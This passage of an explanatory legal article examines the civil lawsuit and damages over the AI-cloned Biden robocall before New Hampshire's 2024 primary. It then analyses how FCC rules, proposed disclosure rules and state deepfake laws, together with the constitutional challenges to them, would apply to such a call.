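James Fieseher, Nancy Marashio and Patricia Gingrich, the voters who sued Kramer, had all realised the call was not from Biden and voted in the primary. The New Hampshire and national branches of the League joined them as plaintiffs. The League said it had diverted staff and money to tell voters the call was false.

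They also sued Lingo, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting. Their case rested on four laws, which the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) examined one by one. The damages are per voter, before any increase for deliberate misconduct.

| Law | What it prohibits | Basic damages |
|---|---|---|
| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) | Intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, or attempting to | None sought |
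| Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) | Calling a home with an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent, unless an exemption applies | $500 |
| New Hampshire RSA 664:14-a | Sending a prerecorded political message that does not identify who sent it and who paid | $1,000 |
| New Hampshire RSA 664:14-b | Knowingly misrepresenting the origin of a political call | $1,000 |

The two state claims were the most straightforward. Kramer's recording did not name him or anyone who had paid for it, and both the voice and the caller ID misrepresented where the call came from. The TCPA claim did not depend on the FCC's later ruling that AI voices count as artificial, because the message was also prerecorded. The court could hold Kramer responsible for the companies he had used to place the calls, even though he had not dialled the numbers himself.

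In March 2025, the court refused a request by Life and Voice Broadcasting to dismiss the Voting Rights Act claim. It held that the robocall, as the plaintiffs described it, could be an attempt to intimidate or coerce people into not voting. The court said the call had conveyed "implicit threats" that voting in January would harm a person's vote in November and undermine Biden's re-election.

This is a broad reading of intimidation. The call gave false advice but did not threaten anyone with violence, arrest or the loss of a job, and a listener who believed it might have felt misled rather than frightened. But people can be pressured by the prospect of losing something they value, and a committed Democrat might value a vote against Trump in November that way. The ruling only allowed the claim to go forward, and the plaintiffs never had to prove it at trial.

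Courts also disagree about whether private citizens may sue under section 11(b). A federal court in Washington state has allowed such a suit, but one in Alabama has held that private citizens may not bring them. Lingo raised the issue in New Hampshire but settled before the court ruled on it. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc later assumed, without deciding, that the voters and the League could sue. The voters' damages came entirely from the other three laws, so they did not depend on the answer.

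### The companies' settlements

The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Lingo under an agreement filed on 26 March 2025. Two months later the court approved a settlement with Life and Voice Broadcasting, in which the companies acknowledged that the robocall "had the potential to intimidate voters". That wording is not an admission that the call was illegal or that the companies broke the law.

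The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) required no payment to the voters, but it changed how the two companies must handle calls. Clients have to sign a statement for each caller ID they want to use, and an automated system checks that the client who signed it is the one using the number. An employee must then listen to the recording before approving a campaign. If the companies find spoofing or intimidation during the review, they must cancel the contract without a refund, stop working with the client and alert the authorities.

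The signed statements might not have stopped Kramer, since someone willing to use Sullivan's number could also lie on a form. Listening to the recording is the better safeguard, because a trained reviewer should be suspicious of a message in the president's voice that tells Democrats to save their votes, especially when a consultant ordered it. The court can punish the companies for contempt if they break the agreement.

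### Kramer's default and the damages

Kramer never answered the lawsuit. The plaintiffs showed they had delivered the court papers to him despite what the judge called his "apparent efforts to avoid service", and the court declared him in default in August 2024. That September, they asked for a default judgment, a civil judgment against a defendant who does not respond, but the court denied the request because the claims against the companies were still pending. They asked again after the settlements, and Kramer did not attend the hearing on 9 September 2025.

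Saint-Marc recommended the following month that the district judge rule for the plaintiffs on all four claims. The basic damages were $2,500 for each voter, made up of $500 under the TCPA and $1,000 under each of the two state laws. She tripled this to $7,500 each because Kramer had acted knowingly and wilfully, bringing the total for the three voters to $22,500.

The judge relied on the FCC's forfeiture order, which she called persuasive, as evidence of Kramer's state of mind. The FCC's findings helped the voters obtain a larger award, although the Supreme Court later made clear that a court would give those findings no weight in a Justice Department suit to collect the fine.

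### An injunction for the whole country

The plaintiffs also wanted a permanent injunction, a court order forbidding Kramer to do the same thing again. Saint-Marc agreed that Kramer was likely to repeat his conduct, given his attitude, and that money could not make up for interference with the right to vote.

The injunction she recommended would bar Kramer from:

- running a deceptive and coercive robocall campaign that intimidates voters or attempts to;
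- using automatic dialling equipment for election calls that contain a deepfake of someone who has not consented;
- displaying misleading caller ID on election calls;
- sending prerecorded political messages that do not disclose, within 30 seconds, whom they are for and who paid;
- misrepresenting the origin of a political call.

She proposed applying these bans throughout the United States. Courts may grant an injunction only as broad as the plaintiffs need, but one plaintiff was the League's national organisation, which might have to respond to a fake robocall in any state.

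The plaintiffs had also asked for a general order that Kramer obey the Voting Rights Act, the TCPA and the two New Hampshire laws. Saint-Marc refused because federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so that the person bound by it knows in advance what could be punished as contempt. She was especially cautious because Kramer had not taken part in the case or agreed to any terms. Even so, her first and last bans closely follow the wording of the statutes, and the last one refers to state law for its meaning.

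### Why the acquittal did not block the lawsuit

Saint-Marc addressed Kramer's acquittal in a footnote. The jury had considered different statutes and could convict only if the state proved its case beyond reasonable doubt. Plaintiffs in a civil case normally need to show only that their claims are more likely true than not, and evidence can meet that standard but still leave a jury with reasonable doubt.

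The different laws probably mattered even more than the different standards of proof. To convict Kramer of the felony, jurors had to find that he knowingly tried to stop people from voting. The state law on prerecorded messages required no such finding. He had to say who had sent the call even if he sincerely wanted to warn the public. The impersonation charge required jurors to find that he had represented himself as a candidate, but he could be liable for misrepresenting the origin of a political call even if he had not.

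Because Kramer defaulted, the court treated the facts in the complaint as true and decided only whether they amounted to a violation of the law. He chose not to present a defence, so nobody cross-examined the voters or argued that the primary was a straw poll. The judgment therefore does not show that a civil jury would have rejected the defence that succeeded in Laconia.

The court later ordered Kramer to pay the voters. He defied the order, citing his acquittal, the Associated Press reported. This leaves him in a weaker position than someone who ignores an FCC fine, because a court judgment is already an enforceable debt and the voters can collect it without winning another trial.

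## How later laws would treat the same call

On 8 February 2024, two weeks before the public learned Kramer's name, the FCC ruled on how federal robocall law applies to AI voices. State legislators then passed laws specifically on deepfakes. Someone who made the same call today would face more rules than Kramer did, but some of the new rules fit his conduct less well than the old ones.

### AI voices under the robocall law

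The TCPA, one of the laws the voters sued Kramer under, restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that this phrase covers AI-generated voices, including cloned ones. The ruling took effect the day it was issued. The agency was interpreting a 1991 law rather than creating a new offence, and a federal appeals court had already described artificial voices in similar terms in 2023.

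AI robocalls remain legal, subject to the same restrictions as other artificial-voice calls, according to *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Some headlines had wrongly reported that the FCC made them illegal.

Those restrictions depend on the kind of phone. A caller needs the recipient's consent before using an AI voice in a call to a cellphone, except in an emergency or under an FCC exemption. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) explains that the FCC has exempted noncommercial calls to home lines since 1992. These callers may call the same line up to three times in 30 days and must offer an automated way to opt out. On either kind of phone, the message must begin by identifying who is responsible for it.

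A plaintiff suing under the TCPA over calls to cellphones would have to show that Kramer was responsible for a call with an artificial or prerecorded voice and that the recipient had not agreed to it. None of his trial defences would help him, because the TCPA applies regardless of whether an election is taking place, whose voice the call resembles or what the caller hopes to achieve. His motive could affect only the size of the damages.

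Kramer would have a stronger argument about calls to home lines, since he was not selling anything and had planned one round of calls. But his recording did not say who was behind it, and the only opt-out number it gave was Kathy Sullivan's.

The TCPA is easy to apply to Kramer because it covers true and false messages alike. A genuine recording of Biden, sent to cellphones without consent, would break the same rule as the fake. Robert Weissman, president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, welcomed the FCC's ruling but said it was "not enough to safeguard citizens and our elections", in the group's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem*.

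### The proposed disclosure rules

In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers who use an AI-generated voice to say so at the start of every call (*Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*, 2024). Under that rule, Kramer would have had to disclose that the voice was AI-generated before the fake Biden message began. Consumer Reports and AARP, which represents older Americans, supported the proposal, while political consultants opposed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls*. It was still a proposal when the comment period closed that October.

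A separate FCC proposal would have required broadcasters to disclose AI-generated content in political advertisements on radio, television and cable. It would not have banned such content or applied to phone calls. Brendan Carr, then a commissioner and now the FCC's chairman, objected in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024) that the agency was echoing a DNC-backed initiative and imposing new rules on political speech "at the eleventh hour".

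The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, also decided against a new AI rule and explained how its existing rules on misrepresentation apply to AI. Those rules forbid candidates and their agents to pose as a rival in a damaging way, and forbid anyone to pose as a candidate's representative to raise money. Kramer did not ask for money, so investigators would have had to show that he was acting as an agent of Dean Phillips, whose campaign denied any part in the call.

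Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads* concluded in 2026 that the federal proposals on AI in political advertising "did not lead to national rules".

### The petition to drop the consent rule

By then the FCC was considering a request to let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices in calls to cellphones without the recipient's consent. The Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, had filed the request on 31 August 2026. According to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), it includes AI-generated voices and covers noncommercial political calls by anyone. The agency accepted replies until 19 October, 15 days before the midterm elections.

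The group proposed roughly the conditions that already apply to home lines, including the limit of three calls in 30 days. It argued that the present rule discourages political speech, which the First Amendment protects. In ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), its president, David McIntosh, pointed out that the FCC already treats wireless calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctors' appointments more leniently. The group also said the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate.

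The comparison is partly persuasive, because political speech usually receives stronger constitutional protection than a delivery notice. But a delivery call normally concerns something the recipient ordered, while a campaign may call voters who have had no contact with it.

Consumer advocates said the proposed limits would achieve little. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, a National Consumer Law Center article, Rouzer (2026) noted that every campaign, political committee and nonprofit could make its own three calls. Callers would also have ten days to honour a request to stop, which is a long time just before an election. EPIC, a privacy organisation, argued that unwanted political calls are no less disruptive than other unwanted calls. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation".

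If the FCC had granted such a waiver before Kramer's call, people he reached on cellphones would have lost their simplest claim, that they had not consented to the call. But the petition asks the FCC to waive only the consent requirement. Callers would still have to identify themselves, and the laws against spoofing and voter deception would still apply. Those laws generally require more proof than the consent rule, particularly of the caller's intent.

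The FCC could have ruled in late October, in time for the vote on 3 November. On 30 October, EPIC was still urging it to reject the petition, and no public report of a decision had appeared by early December.

### New Hampshire's two deepfake laws

New Hampshire passed two relevant laws in 2024. One requires a label on election deepfakes, and the other makes it a crime to use a deepfake to harm the person it depicts. Both took effect after Kramer's call, so prosecutors could not have used them against him.

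Representative Angela Brennan, a Democrat, introduced the labelling law and said she hoped it would deter misinformation, according to Richardson's *New Hampshire law requires more transparency in AI-generated political ads* (2024). The labelling law began as the New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1596-FN* (2024) and now appears in the state's statutes as *Synthetic Media and Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes*. The criminal law comes from the General Court's *House Bill 1432-FN* (2024).

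| | Labelling law (HB 1596) | Criminal law (HB 1432) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 August 2024 | 1 January 2025 |
| When it applies | Within 90 days of an election with a candidate for office on the ballot | At any time |
| Who is depicted | "a candidate, election official, or party on the state or local ballot" | Any identifiable person |
| What the person responsible must know or intend | Knew or should have known that it was a deepfake | Acted knowingly, to embarrass, harass, entrap, defame, extort or otherwise harm the person's finances or reputation |
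| Effect of a label | Makes distribution lawful under this law | No exception for labelled material |
| Consequences in the text | The candidate or official depicted can seek a court order, damages and legal costs | Class B felony; the person depicted can also sue |

Under the labelling law, an audio message must state at its beginning and end that AI generated or manipulated it and that it depicts something that did not happen. A message longer than two minutes must repeat the statement at least every two minutes. If Kramer had wanted only to demonstrate the technology, he could have complied and still shown voters how convincing a cloned voice can be.

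Kramer's call would meet most of the law's conditions. It went out two days before the primary, and he knew the voice was fake but did not label it as fake. His reasons would not matter. The argument that the primary was a straw poll would be weak, since the law requires only an election with a candidate for office on the ballot, and Phillips was on it.

Biden was not on the ballot. At the criminal trial, Kramer's lawyer could argue only that "a candidate for office" should mean a declared candidate in that race. The labelling law mentions the ballot, which strengthens that argument. Biden's lawyers could reply that "on the state or local ballot" describes only "party", the last item in the list, because election officials do not normally appear on ballots as officials. Both readings are plausible, so the labelling law, which legislators passed a few months after the fake Biden call, may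 not cover the same call.

A smaller problem is that the statute's definition of a deepfake refers to a voice that someone has "digitally altered", but the software Carpenter used generated new speech. The statute also defines "synthetic media", which includes newly created recordings, but the prohibition does not use that term. A court would probably still apply the law to cloned voices, because it expressly covers messages created with generative AI.

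Even if Biden could sue, the section does not give the same right to Sullivan or the voters who received the call.

The criminal law avoids the dispute about the ballot because it protects any identifiable person, and listeners could identify Biden without hearing his name. But prosecutors would have to prove that Kramer meant to harm Biden, and his claim that he wanted to warn the public would help him more here than it did against the suppression charge. Misleading voters is not one of the purposes the law lists. Prosecutors could argue that a message telling Democrats not to vote was bound to damage Biden's reputation, but that would not necessarily prove that damaging it was Kramer's purpose.

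Both laws exempt satire, news reports that acknowledge doubts about a recording, and platforms that host other people's material. They also exempt material that depends substantially on a human impersonator who does not use AI, so neither would have applied to Kramer's call if an impressionist had voiced it, though the older laws still would have.

The New Hampshire General Court's *HB630* (2025) proposed rewriting the labelling law to prevent the spread of candidate deepfakes before an election. Its text was public by April 2025, two months before the jury acquitted Kramer, so it was not a response to the verdict.

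### Bans and labels in other states

By July 2026, 31 states had passed laws on AI-generated election content, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. About two years earlier, 11 states had, by Broadcast Law Blog's count. Most of these laws require labels. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive political deepfakes even if they carry a label.

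Most laws with a time limit apply for 90 days before an election. Vermont joined the states with a 90-day labelling rule in 2026, State and Federal Communications (2026) reported. Texas uses 30 days, and Colorado uses 60 before a primary. Kramer's call would fall within any of these periods.

In a state that requires labels, whoever brings the case would mainly have to prove that AI made the recording, that it met the state's definition of deceptive material and that it lacked the required label. Some states also require proof that the defendant meant to deceive.

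A label would not protect Kramer under a ban, but his purpose could matter more. WashU Law's *Political Media* explains that Minnesota prohibits unauthorised deepfakes of candidates if someone circulates them to injure the candidate or influence the election. Kramer could tell a Minnesota jury that he wanted to influence regulators, not the result. That defence would be weaker under Maryland's law, which requires an intent to deceive voters, because Kramer needed listeners to believe the voice was Biden's, at least for a while, even if he planned to reveal the truth later.

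States also differ on who can bring a case. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), another Wiley alert, most states let the depicted candidate sue whoever paid for the material. In a few, including Maryland, only the state can enforce the law. Penalties range from small fines to prison.

### Constitutional challenges and federal intervention

The First Amendment limits how much states can restrict political deepfakes, since it protects much political speech that is exaggerated, unfair or even false. Deepfake laws are most vulnerable to constitutional challenge when they also cover satire.

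In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the video maker Christopher Kohls challenged California's AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election content. A federal court blocked much of the law in 2024, finding that it probably restricted too much protected expression, including satire. X Corp., which runs the social media platform X, also won a challenge to a California law requiring large platforms to block political deepfakes. In early 2026, a federal court in Hawaii struck down that state's election deepfake law. Wiley's June 2026 alert described both states' laws as overturned because they did not exempt satire.

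X Corp. has also challenged Minnesota's ban in *X Corp. v. Ellison*. In July 2026, MultiState still listed Minnesota among the states with a complete ban and named only California and Hawaii as states where courts had blocked enforcement.

Kramer's call worked only if people took it seriously, so it was not satire. He might still benefit from a satirist's lawsuit, because courts can strike down a law that restricts far too much protected speech, even if the state could lawfully punish some of the people it covers.

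A narrower law against lying about how voting works would be easier to defend. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. New Hampshire's suppression law is closer to such a law than to a general ban on deepfakes. Kramer's script would still be open to dispute, because it only implied its false claim.

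The federal government could also override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and MultiState's July 2026 survey attributed the blocked election laws to free-speech rulings, not to federal intervention. Even if Congress overrode state AI laws, New Hampshire could probably still use the two statutes under which it prosecuted Kramer, since neither mentions AI.

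### What the acquittal implies for new laws

The acquittal can be read as showing that states need specific deepfake laws. The older statutes depended on Kramer's intent and Biden's candidacy, and his lawyer could raise doubts about both. A well-drafted labelling law would depend on whether AI had made the voice and whether the recording disclosed it. Kramer's admissions and the recording would be enough to settle both questions, without any inquiry into his motives.

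The other reading is that existing law already covered what he did. The FCC fined him for spoofing, and a federal court ordered damages under robocall laws that legislators had not written with AI in mind. The FCC may also have had a case under the TCPA. Halm, Nelson and Kuka (2024), in *Two FCC actions on AI*, noted that the agency's proposed fine did not accuse Kramer of violating that law. The FCC had used the TCPA to fine Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman about $5.1 million for 2020 robocalls that did not use a cloned voice but falsely warned people that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection.

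The second reading explains Kramer's case better. Nobody at the trial disputed that the voice was fake, and someone who had used a human impressionist could have raised the same straw-poll defence. Under New Hampshire's labelling law, the lawyers would still have argued about Biden's absence from the ballot.

But the civil cases depended on Kramer's decisions to use the telephone, display someone else's number and leave his own name off the recording, all of which another person could easily avoid. If he had posted the same audio anonymously on social media, the spoofing and robocall laws would not have applied. Prosecutors could still have charged him with voter suppression, but they would again have had to prove what he was trying to do. A labelling law that clearly covered write-in candidates would have given Biden a claim that did not depend on Kramer's motive.
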